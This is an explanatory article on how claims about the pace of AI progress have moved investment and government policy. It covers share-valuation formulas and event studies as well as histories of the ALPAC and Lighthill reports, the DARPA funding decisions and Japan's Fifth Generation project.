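# How claims that AI is slowing down or speeding up move money and policy

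## What claims about the pace of AI are and how they can move money and law

Claims about the pace of AI are statements about how fast artificial intelligence is improving, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, and who is ahead. People have made them since the field began in the 1950s. Investors now value chip makers partly on how much computing power they expect AI companies to buy. Cloud companies decide how many data centres to build, and governments decide whether to regulate AI systems, subsidise chip factories or stop a rival from buying chips. These decisions depend partly on how fast AI will improve, which no one can observe in advance, and even current progress is hard to measure. Investors, companies and governments therefore rely on research papers, test scores, press leaks, chief executives' remarks and open letters.

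### Four kinds of statement

A newspaper might use the headline "AI slowdown" for a story about a disappointing new model or for one about the September 2026 call to slow AI development. The people behind those two stories may hold opposite beliefs about the technology.

A slowdown claim is a statement that AI progress is slowing or has stopped, and an acceleration claim is a statement that it is fast or getting faster. Later evidence can confirm either kind of claim.

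A claim about who is ahead ranks companies or countries, and by itself it doesn't imply anything about how fast AI is improving. A follower can close a gap because the leader has stalled or because the follower has sped up. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, but investors could sell without believing that AI was slowing down.

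A call to slow down is a proposal, so unlike the other three it cannot be true or false. It usually rests on an acceleration claim, since someone who thought AI had stalled would have little reason to ask for a halt. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos that show this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly because it expects AI to surpass human intelligence and pursue goals of its own. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also expects AI to transform society, but he wants regulators out of the way. People on Andreessen's side are often called accelerationists. That label refers to the policy they want, whereas an acceleration claim is only about what is happening, and many people who make such claims want the opposite policy.

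The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is the exception in Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison. It defends refusing harmful systems on the ground that they hurt marginalised communities today, an argument that would hold even if progress stopped. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text for each camp, so their comparison shows that the positions exist but not how common they are.

### Expected demand

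Claims about the pace of AI move money most directly by changing sales forecasts. If AI keeps improving, more people will pay for AI software and its makers will need more chips than if it stalls. Share prices respond at once because they depend on what investors expect in future years. In the standard account, explained for students in OpenStax's *Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)*, a share is worth the present value of all its future dividends.

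Suppose a company will pay its owners an amount C in a year's time, and the payment then grows at a rate g every year for ever. Investors require a yearly return of r. The first payment is worth C/(1 + r) today, the second is worth C(1 + g)/(1 + r)², and so on. As long as g is smaller than r, the whole series adds up to

V = C/(r − g)

With r at 10% and g at 6%, the company is worth C/0.04, or 25C. If a convincing slowdown claim leads investors to lower their estimate of g to 5%, the value falls to C/0.05, or 20C. The company has lost a fifth of its value, though its earnings have not yet changed and next year's payment is still C.

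The closer g is to r, the larger the effect. The same one-point cut in growth lowers a company's value by an eighth if its expected growth was 3%, and by a third if it was 8%. Payne and Finch, who wrote about the formula for finance teachers, warn that its result is very sensitive to the relationship between the required return and the assumed growth rate.

The effect on a share price also depends on how long investors expect a slowdown to last. The formula assumes one growth rate for ever, which no company achieves, so analysts often split the future into stages. In his lecture notes on valuation, Damodaran assumes that the earnings of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO will grow at 9.73% for five years and at 5% from then on. If growth in the example above drops from 6% to 5% for only five years and then recovers, the value falls from 25C to just under 24C, a loss of about 4%. A report that the next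 model is late should therefore lower the price far less than a report that the whole method has reached its limit. If a minor delay cuts a share price by a fifth, either investors have read it as a sign of a permanent slowdown or the price was fragile for other reasons.

In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged technology companies focused on AI particularly vulnerable should "expectations around the impact of AI become less optimistic" (Insurance Journal, 2025). A Bank staff note, *All chips in!* (2025), explained that AI shares often had prices so high relative to earnings that they implied high future growth. By July 2026, the committee thought the valuations were even more stretched, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*.

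### Fear of a rival and deadlines for lawmakers

Governments respond less to how far AI has advanced than to the fear that someone else will get there first. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, a 2026 legal essay by Boine, traces one such fear from Go, a board game with deep prestige in China, to an industrial subsidy. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

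The Chinese plan then alarmed Americans. A national commission on AI that Congress set up in 2018 complained in its final report in March 2021 that the Go result had shocked other nations into action but not the United States. It recommended heavy federal investment in chip-making, and in 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act with $52 billion in subsidies for semiconductor manufacturers.

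CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of framing AI. Competition was the most common, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. But more than 95% of the articles used none of the four. Most coverage was plain company news, and a reader of ordinary newspapers could have missed the talk of a race altogether.

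Lawmakers are also under time pressure. In 1980, the technology scholar David Collingridge argued that nobody can foresee a new technology's effects early on, and that by the time they are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing course is hard and expensive. A claim that AI is speeding up implies that lawmakers have less time to act before that point, while a claim that it is slowing down suggests they can wait.

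Boine's example is the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters were thinking of the algorithms behind the scandals of the late 2010s, such as biased tools for hiring and predicting crime. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fitted none of their categories. Under pressure to finish, the drafters took advice from researchers who believed in scaling, the idea that models improve predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The final law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

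The Act's threshold is based on the belief that computing power drives AI progress. If computing power stops being a good guide to ability, the threshold will pick out the wrong models. Boine thinks it already misses some harmful models, because companion chatbots that simulate friendship for teenagers need only modest ones.

### Self-fulfilment

Belief in progress can also bring in the money that produces the progress. This is especially true in AI, where a developer who persuades investors to pay for a larger training run has a good chance of getting a better model. Boine argues that most of the people who first joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sincerely believed in its mission of building a machine as capable as a human at every task, and that this conviction led them to results most people had thought impossible. Boine leaves open whether they can reach that goal. A claim that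 AI is slowing down can have the opposite effect, scaring off funders so that developers train fewer large models and progress slows. The claim then looks accurate, even if it was wrong when it was made.

Economists call the study of such stories narrative economics. In a presidential address of that title to the American Economic Association, Shiller (2017) defined a narrative as a simple story or easily expressed explanation of events that people want to pass on because it stirs emotion or seems to serve their interests. He modelled the spread of narratives on that of a disease. In his account, a recession can deepen because frightening stories lead people to put off buying furniture, hiring staff or starting a business. He acknowledged that he knew of no controlled experiment showing that changing narratives cause economic fluctuations, and that the cause might run from the economy to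 the stories.

In *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, Flynn and Sastry (2024) scored the language in American public companies' annual reports and earnings calls as optimistic or pessimistic, then followed what the companies did. Optimistic firms increased hiring by 3.6 percentage points more than pessimistic ones. *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy*, a shorter account by Flynn and Sastry (2025), puts the figure at 2.6 points.

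The optimistic firms later had lower profitability and stock returns, and their managers' sales forecasts were too high, which suggests that the managers didn't sound cheerful because they knew something good was coming. The effect on hiring also held when the change in tone came from a chief executive's death, illness or voluntary retirement. The economists estimate that swings in optimism account for 32% of the output lost in the recession of the early 2000s and 18% of that lost in the recession of 2008 and 2009.

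Excitement about AI was among the narratives they measured, though these estimates are for optimism in general. They also found that stories about particular subjects, such as a new technology, are more volatile than the general mood and more likely to take over completely or die out, depending on how many firms believe them at the start. This gives some support to the idea that a well-timed claim about AI could have more influence than its evidence justifies, though not for governments, which the data do not cover.

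Sociologists had earlier reached a similar conclusion by studying laboratories. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) proposed that scholars study how people use predictions in the present to gather resources and manage uncertainty, rather than try to predict the future themselves. Their case was xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. In the early 1990s, one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. The field attracted a lot of money, but the human immune system proved harder to get around than researchers had hoped, and by the time of the interviews patients' groups had moved their hopes to stem cells. Belief in a technology can attract funding, but the technology still has to work. Scaling has worked for AI in a way that pig organs did not for surgery, so the idea that predictions of progress help bring it about is more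 plausible for AI than for most fields.

Brown and Michael also borrowed the idea of a "certainty trough" from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People who use research results without producing them are the most confident in them. The researchers themselves know how shaky the results are, and outsiders distrust them for other reasons. A scientist who is also an entrepreneur can be doubtful in the lab and then confident in front of investors.

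Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints, but a promise to transform civilisation at some unstated date can hold attention and investment for years because it is nearly impossible to check. This argument applies fairly well to claims about distant superhuman machines, but poorly to claims about the next model, which customers can try for themselves.

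### What would show that a claim was the cause

When a share price or a law changes after a claim about the pace of AI, the claim may not be the cause. At a minimum, the claim has to come before the decision that led to the change. It helps if the people who acted left documents that cite the claim. There should also be a plausible account of what they would have done without the claim, and no other cause that explains their action equally well.

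The Go story meets these tests better for the United States than for China. The Chinese plan came two months after the match in Wuzhen, but a national strategy running to 2030 was probably in draft before then. Canada published its own AI strategy in March 2017, before the match, and many governments were doing the same, so China might well have produced a plan anyway. The American commission's report mentions Go explicitly, but it also gives another reason for subsidising chip factories, which is that the United States depended on imports from Taiwan, 110 miles from the Chinese mainland. That worry would have existed at any pace of AI progress. Even an explicit mention can mislead, because officials sometimes cite a claim to justify what they had already decided. Shiller similarly distinguished narratives that change behaviour from narratives that merely report it.

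For share prices economists have a more exact tool, the event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes it as a measure of the effect of a specific event on the value of a firm. The researcher chooses an event window, often the day of an announcement and the day after. From an earlier stretch of trading, perhaps 120 days, the researcher estimates how the share usually moves with the whole market. The difference between the actual return in the window and the return this relationship predicts is the abnormal return:

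abnormal return = R − (a + b × Rₘ)

Here R is the share's return, Rₘ is the market's return, and a and b come from the earlier period. If a is zero and b is 1.5, the share normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market, so it should fall 3% on a day when the market falls 2%. If the share falls 8% instead, the abnormal return is minus 5%, which the researcher attributes to the event. This method is useful because it is quick, whereas the effect on a firm's output might take months or years to appear.

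In *Event Studies in Management Research*, McWilliams and Siegel (1997) say that an event study's inference assumes an efficient market that absorbs news quickly, an event nobody had anticipated, and no other important news in the same window. They call the last assumption perhaps the most critical. If a central bank raises interest rates on the afternoon that a laboratory's disappointing results leak, the method cannot separate the two effects. Longer windows take in more unrelated news, and some of the 29 studies they reviewed used windows running from 90 days before the event to 90 days after.

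The method has other problems when applied to claims about AI. The claims seldom have a single clear date, because a rumour may circulate before a newspaper prints it and an executive denies it. Samples are small, often one event and a few companies whose shares rise and fall together. AI companies also make up a growing part of the American indices used to represent "the market", so bad news about AI lowers the benchmark for normal returns and makes the abnormal return look too small. The result measures what investors came to believe about the claim, and they may have been wrong.

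## The ALPAC and Lighthill reports and the funding cuts of 1966 to 1974

Governments paid for most early AI research, so the first claims that AI was slowing down affected grants rather than share prices. Histories of AI usually trace the first AI winter, the mid-1970s fall in funding and interest, to the 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation in the United States and the 1973 Lighthill report on AI research in Britain. Grant tables and letters from the time show that some funding had begun to shift before either report came out.

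### The ALPAC committee

During the Cold War, American agencies wanted to read Soviet science quickly and cheaply. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into clear English. Funding followed, and by 1962 there were 12 machine translation research groups in the United States and 48 worldwide, according to Josselson (1971).

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), on behalf of the NSF, the Department of Defense and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Two of its members had done research on machine translation and lost faith in it.

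ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) counted a text as machine-translated only if a computer had turned it from a foreign language into useful English without a human editor. It concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by that standard. In one of the samples it printed, a list of seeds used in space experiments included "onion/bow" because the Russian word *luk* means both and the program could not choose. The 1954 sentences read better because the demonstrators had chosen them in advance and built the dictionary and grammar around them.

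The committee also cited a test in which people read Russian documents in three English versions. In physics, readers of raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After a human editor corrected the output, the gaps shrank to 3%, 11% and 13%. In the earth sciences, editing barely improved comprehension.

Editing also used up the savings from machine translation. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, against $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office that used freelancers, charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and science editors generally ranked its work higher. Translators were not scarce either, since the Service used about 300 of its 4,000 in an average month.

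ALPAC put government spending on machine translation at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the total for research in the United States was closer to $12 to $13 million. The $20 million included funding for a British group and for a linguistics project that few people counted as machine translation, as well as Air Force money that probably went to computer equipment.

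The committee wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, not to abandon the field. Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for this, more than the average of about $2 million a year that ALPAC said the government had been spending. He made the estimate because colleagues feared that officials would read the report as a reason to cut everything.

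### Whether ALPAC caused the cuts

Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC for *Science*, wrote that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic and reducing their funds for four or five years. The grants listed in the National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to the ALPAC report, only partly support this. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964 and fell to $680,000 in 1965. The CIA's grants to Georgetown stopped in 1963. But the NSF's grants, added up by date, rose from about $650,000 in 1961 to $1.5 million in 1964.

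Some researchers had also become pessimistic before ALPAC reported. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published a survey arguing that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible in principle. Translation projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Others continued after the report, with Wayne State's lasting until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975.

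ALPAC therefore can't have started the decline, but it probably made it deeper and much longer. The NSF was still increasing its support when it asked for advice, and might have continued without the report. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, blamed ALPAC for the "virtual elimination" of government support, though he thought the reduction was timely because the existing projects had run out of ideas. Lehmann (1978), who had a stake in the matter because he had led the Texas project, wrote that progress virtually ceased.

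The report also changed what people outside the field believed. Titus (1967) complained that it had generated so much bad publicity that the future of machine translation was uncertain. Hutchins recalls that an interest in the subject became almost shameful. When the revived Texas project hired Jonathan Slocum as its director in 1979, he was highly proficient in computational linguistics but knew virtually nothing about machine translation, a gap he attributes to ALPAC in *Later Years*. The claim of a slowdown thus helped cause one, because fewer researchers learned about the problem and fewer tried to solve it.

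### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer, the DEC-10. In 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids and a former director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, but he had no background in AI. He spent about two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his report in July 1972. The council published it with replies in 1973.

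The *Lighthill Report* (1973) sorted the field by purpose. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines built to replace people at particular tasks, such as recognising printed characters or guiding missiles. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Both had clear aims and had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped.

Category B was the "bridge" between A and C, and Lighthill's main example was building robots that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. He thought this work worth funding only if it helped A or C, and found that it had done little for either. Without a convincing category B, the council had no single field called artificial intelligence to support.

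His main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program solving a problem has ten options at each step. Looking n steps ahead means examining 10ⁿ sequences, so six steps require a million and twelve a trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. In general, with b options per step, a computer k times faster gains

extra steps = log k / log b

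Faster machines would therefore not make blind search practical. Programs could cut down the search with heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising options, but Lighthill thought the useful ones came from human knowledge of the particular subject. A program that played chess well relied on what people knew about chess, and this did not provide a general theory of intelligence.

### The replies and the televised debate

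Four researchers replied in the same volume. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh accepted that AI's main value was in explaining human thought but objected that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended AI's contribution to psychology. Michie, who had the most to lose, complained that Lighthill was unqualified, had been hasty, and had consulted too few experts.

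In June 1973 the BBC broadcast a debate from the Royal Institution in London on whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Lighthill faced Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence".

McCarthy also argued in print, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, that Lighthill's scheme had no place for AI's central purpose, the study of how anything, whether a person or a machine, can represent information and solve problems. He said Category B looked pointless because Lighthill had judged it by other fields' goals. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that heuristics existed to deal with it.

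He conceded, though, that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with specific dates and been wrong. He rated AI's progress as "only moderately successful". He and Lighthill differed little on AI's record up to 1973. Their main disagreement was over whether the council should pay for basic research with no application in view.

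### What the Science Research Council already wanted

An overview published with the archived Lighthill report says the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. But Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's and Michie's papers and found that the council had steered Lighthill, its supposedly independent reviewer, before he began. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite strong and adds that the council was worried about costs.

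Agar also traces the verdict to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Flowers could have roughly predicted how such a reviewer would judge robots built without a practical purpose. Michie had already drawn a map of the field very similar to Lighthill's in a 1964 report on computing research, with a bridge between automation and the study of the brain.

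In 1972 the British government also adopted Lord Rothschild's principle that ministries should commission applied research as customers, and it moved part of three research councils' budgets to ministries. The Science Research Council kept its money, but it now had good reason to favour work with visible uses.

The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar cites, found that other Edinburgh departments with heavy teaching loads resented the AI researchers' publicity and freedom from teaching. In 1974 the university reorganised, creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence and leaving Michie with a small separate research unit. AI research also continued at Sussex and Essex.

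Lighthill claimed in a 1982 letter that his report had helped Edinburgh's AI work to flourish. That year Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that it had been short of both. Large-scale British funding returned only with the government's Alvey Programme in the 1980s.

The council's papers suggest that it was looking for grounds to refuse funding, and Lighthill, a Cambridge professor, lent those grounds his authority. Some cuts were likely even without him. But his argument that AI was not a single field was more damaging than a complaint about cost would have been, because it implied that officials should divide the subject among other fields.

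### The Mansfield Amendment and DARPA

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) was the largest funder of AI. In the 1960s it funded able people with few conditions. In 1963 it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for Project MAC, a computing project that included the university's AI group.

In November 1969, Congress passed a military spending law with a clause named after Senator Mike Mansfield. It barred the Department of Defense from paying for research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". During the Vietnam War, Mansfield and his allies wanted to limit the military's role in civilian science, which was a reason to vote for the clause whether or not one believed that AI had stalled.

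A year later Congress loosened the test, requiring only that the defence secretary judge a project to have a potential relationship with a military function. The strict wording had applied for only one budget year, but managers went on asking what each project was for. In 1972, before Lighthill had published anything about AI, ARPA stopped paying for Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that planned its own route around a set of rooms.

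DARPA's speech programme ended a few years later, when the agency declined to pay for a second stage. In 1971 it had begun a five-year effort, costing about $15 million, to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy handled 1,011 words and got about 95% of sentences right. Harpy stored every sentence it could accept as a path through one large network and followed only the most promising paths, which worked because the permitted sentences were few and rigid.

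DARPA's speech programme reached its planned end and met its main target, and Carnegie Mellon's team was still at work in 1976. Popular histories often say that DARPA cancelled a Carnegie Mellon speech contract worth $3 million a year in 1974, but that sum is about what the whole programme cost each year, shared among several contractors. DARPA was reluctant to renew the programme because of doubts that Harpy's method would extend to ordinary speech, and those doubts did not come from Lighthill.

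### Which criticisms proved right

ALPAC was right that usable machine translation was not close. In 1967 R. Ross Macdonald, the director of Georgetown's project, told Nelson that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four to five years, but it took decades. ALPAC also saw the value of tools that help human translators, and *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) describes how research turned to such tools and to systems that relied on human help.

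Lighthill was right that blind search could not solve general problems, but he underestimated what speed could achieve in a narrow domain. He was disappointed that chess programs played only like experienced amateurs. McCarthy had bet £250 that they would do better by 1978, and he lost. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining around 200 million positions a second. McCarthy had expected that even master-level play would require programs to grasp "chess ideas", so Deep Blue's success was evidence against his view too.

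Lighthill's categories have held up less well than his arithmetic. He saw only a minor overlap between automation (category A) and the study of the brain (category C), and he placed computer models of nerve-cell networks in category C. Artificial neural networks, loosely inspired by such models, later became the leading method for speech recognition and translation, two of the category A tasks on which he had found progress most disappointing. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

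ALPAC's most lasting mistake was to judge the demand for translation by what American agencies needed from Russian documents, which it found human translators could supply. Hutchins faults the committee for ignoring commerce and industry, where the need to work in several languages was growing. Some users already accepted rough output if it came quickly. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read unedited machine translations from Russian, which cost no less than human translations but arrived much sooner.

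## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the AI boom and bust of 1981 to 1993

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year programme to build computers capable of human-like intelligence. The announcement gave officials abroad a reason to spend money on AI, after the ALPAC and Lighthill reports had given them reasons to refuse it. By the end of 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community had each begun a large computing programme, and a group of American companies had opened a joint laboratory. A commercial boom in AI was already under way, and its collapse in the late 1980s led to the second AI winter.

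### The Japanese plan

Engineers counted computers in generations by their parts: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then chips that held a whole processor. MITI wanted the fifth generation to differ in how it worked as well as in its parts. An ordinary program lists the steps the machine must carry out. The Japanese chose logic programming instead, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. Given that Hanako is Taro's mother, that Taro is Ken's father, and a rule defining "grandmother", the machine can name Ken's grandmother without a step-by-step procedure for finding her. A useful answer may take millions of steps like this, so the engineers planned machines in which many processors would make these deductions at the same time.

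In 1982 the government set up a research institute with Japanese computer manufacturers, which lent it staff. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives figures of about 100 young engineers and a total investment of ¥54.15 billion, which Ishikawa converted to $417 million. Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer* gives a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million. The dollar figures differ mainly because the yen rose so much during the project. By either count, the project's annual spending was less than 1% of what the electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research and development each year.

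### Strategic Computing and the fear of Japan

The loudest American warnings came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan was about to take over a technology that Americans had invented. "The era of reasoning machines is inevitable," he told a House committee. Many computer scientists thought he was exaggerating, but Congress took him seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start a new computing programme, and Battista recommended substantially more.

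That December, Congress approved the programme, called Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over the next ten years, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, includes enough of the internal record to test whether Japan was the reason for the programme.

Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, made a bigger budget for computing research a condition of taking over DARPA's computing office in 1979, and by 1982 he had raised the budget to $82 million. He wanted the money because he believed that the cuts of the 1970s had left good researchers idle, and that chips, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances. He held both views before MITI announced the Fifth Generation project.

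In September 1982 Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan. He wrote that the Japanese had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, and that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". His next draft, in May 1983, named the Soviet Union as the main threat instead and requested a similar amount, $689 million for the first phase.

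Kahn and Cooper also doubted the threat. They and others went to Japan to see the project and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper still used the Japanese threat as an argument. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later, and he admitted he had gone to Japan partly to collect material for that argument.

Fear of Japan helped to pass the plan, though it did not produce it. Roland and Shiman judge that it was Cooper's most persuasive argument on Capitol Hill. Congress would probably have funded the plan without it, though perhaps with less money. President Reagan was raising military spending at a rate unprecedented in peacetime, and Cooper had a military case ready. He had made Kahn add three applications that generals could picture: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, a computerised assistant for fighter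 pilots, and a system to help admirals plan battles. Battista's request for more money than Cooper had asked for is the best evidence that the claim about Japan also affected the size of the budget.

### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American companies responded by paying for joint research themselves. Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, Florida, partly because Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's computer science laboratory, had been writing to company presidents about the Japanese plan. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which opened in September 1983 with 19 member companies. The joining fee was $150,000 and later rose to $1 million. Members chose which research programmes to support, and those that paid for a programme had exclusive use of its patents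 for three years. MCC spent about $300 million in its first eight years.

MCC also led to a change in the law. Rival companies that did research together risked prosecution under antitrust law, and IBM and AT&T, which had both recently been through antitrust cases, stayed out of MCC. In 1984 Congress cut the antitrust damages that joint research ventures could face by two-thirds. MCC's founders had copied part of the Japanese approach they feared, since MITI usually made competing companies cooperate.

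After a British delegation returned from the Tokyo conference where MITI had presented its plans, the British government asked a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to recommend a response. The Alvey Programme began in 1983 with about £350 million for five years, roughly £200 million from the government and the rest from companies. It funded AI research under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

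The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, owed less to the Fifth Generation. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, had been discussing joint research with the heads of Europe's largest electronics companies since about 1980, because they were losing ground to American and Japanese competitors. The Japanese announcement strengthened a case he was already making, much as it did for Kahn. ESPRIT began in 1984 with 1.5 billion ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro) for five years, half of it from companies.

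The Pentagon had also worried about Japanese electronics before 1981. In 1979 it started a programme to improve military chips, at a planned cost of $320 million over six years. Japan's success in cars, televisions and memory chips had already made fear of Japanese competition believable, and MITI's announcement extended that fear to AI.

### The expert systems boom

Investors were also optimistic because some AI programs, called expert systems, had begun to save companies money. An expert system imitates a specialist's judgement in one narrow field. It has a knowledge base, usually a long list of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this", and an inference engine that applies the rules to a particular case. Feigenbaum and his colleagues had built the first, DENDRAL, in the 1960s by interviewing chemists about how they identified molecules from laboratory measurements.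 Feigenbaum concluded that such a program's success depended mainly on the amount and quality of its expert knowledge.

In 1980 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University delivered XCON to the Digital Equipment Corporation. XCON worked out which components a customer's computer order needed, and by the middle of the decade the company estimated that the system was saving it $40 million a year. In 1983 the *CBS Evening News* reported that another expert system, PROSPECTOR, had helped find a deposit of molybdenum, a metal used in steel, in Washington State. New companies formed to build expert systems, and some hired students before they had finished their degrees. Many of the systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used.

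Feigenbaum had a commercial interest in the boom. He had helped found Teknowledge, an expert systems company, and was a large shareholder and board member of another, IntelliCorp. In 1984 both won Strategic Computing contracts, initially worth $1.8 million and $1.3 million, to build general-purpose tools for making expert systems. He had worked on expert systems for almost twenty years and may well have believed everything he told Congress, but both companies stood to gain if he persuaded it.

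In 1983 a typical expert system had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA's Strategic Computing plan called for several systems working together, with 30,000 rules applied at 12,000 a second. Its planners assumed that faster hardware would remove the main obstacle.

### Why the boom ended

Gathering rules turned out to be a bigger problem than computing speed, because someone had to extract each rule from a human expert, write it down and check it against the others. MYCIN, a program for medical diagnosis, had taken 20 person-years to acquire 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person per year. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. Better tools could speed this up, but systems still needed work once they were running. Digital had to revise XCON continually because each new product changed which parts fitted together.

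Expert systems were also brittle. They failed abruptly on cases their rules did not cover, and they had none of the common sense that a human expert can fall back on. Adding rules helped with known gaps but made the systems harder to understand. In 1992 Frederick Hayes-Roth, Teknowledge's chief scientist, wrote that the field still lacked a theory of how to organise knowledge so that a system could grow and remain intelligible.

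The general-purpose tools failed for related reasons. Teknowledge's ABE was supposed to combine many kinds of reasoning in one program, and IntelliCorp tried something similar with KEE. Individual features worked, but neither company could make them all work together. Both largely went back to building custom systems for individual clients.

By 1987 ordinary workstations, which companies could use for many other jobs, had become powerful enough to run Lisp programs well. Few customers would still pay for a specialised machine, and the Lisp machine market collapsed. Customers also wanted software in C, which ran on almost everything. General Motors, one of Teknowledge's main investors, insisted on it, but DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on translating ABE from Lisp. Venture capitalists, who had expected products much sooner, lost patience.

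Claims that AI was slowing down did not set off this collapse, because customers could see the late products and the cheaper workstations for themselves. Such claims had more effect on government funding, where one official's judgement could move millions of dollars.

### The DARPA cuts

In late 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He had just published an essay on the limits of AI, arguing that the field had found no general principles of intelligence. He thought expert systems worked because clever programmers had tailored each one to a narrow task. If so, no general-purpose tool was coming. He likened pursuing AI with existing methods to rowing to the moon, where more rowers would not help.

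Schwartz thought DARPA should act like a surfer and wait for a technology that was already advancing, rather than swim against the current towards a goal. He thought parallel computing was advancing and AI was not. The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz cancelled the driverless vehicle project and told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to expect no more funding after their current contracts.

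Schwartz's cuts are a clearer case of a slowdown claim moving money than either ALPAC or Lighthill, because he both made the claim and controlled the budget. A deficit-reduction law had squeezed Strategic Computing in 1986 and 1987, but in 1988 the programme received $132 million, more than DARPA had expected, and Schwartz still cut AI. He spared work that he thought was progressing, and increased funding for speech recognition and Carnegie Mellon's self-driving research vehicle.

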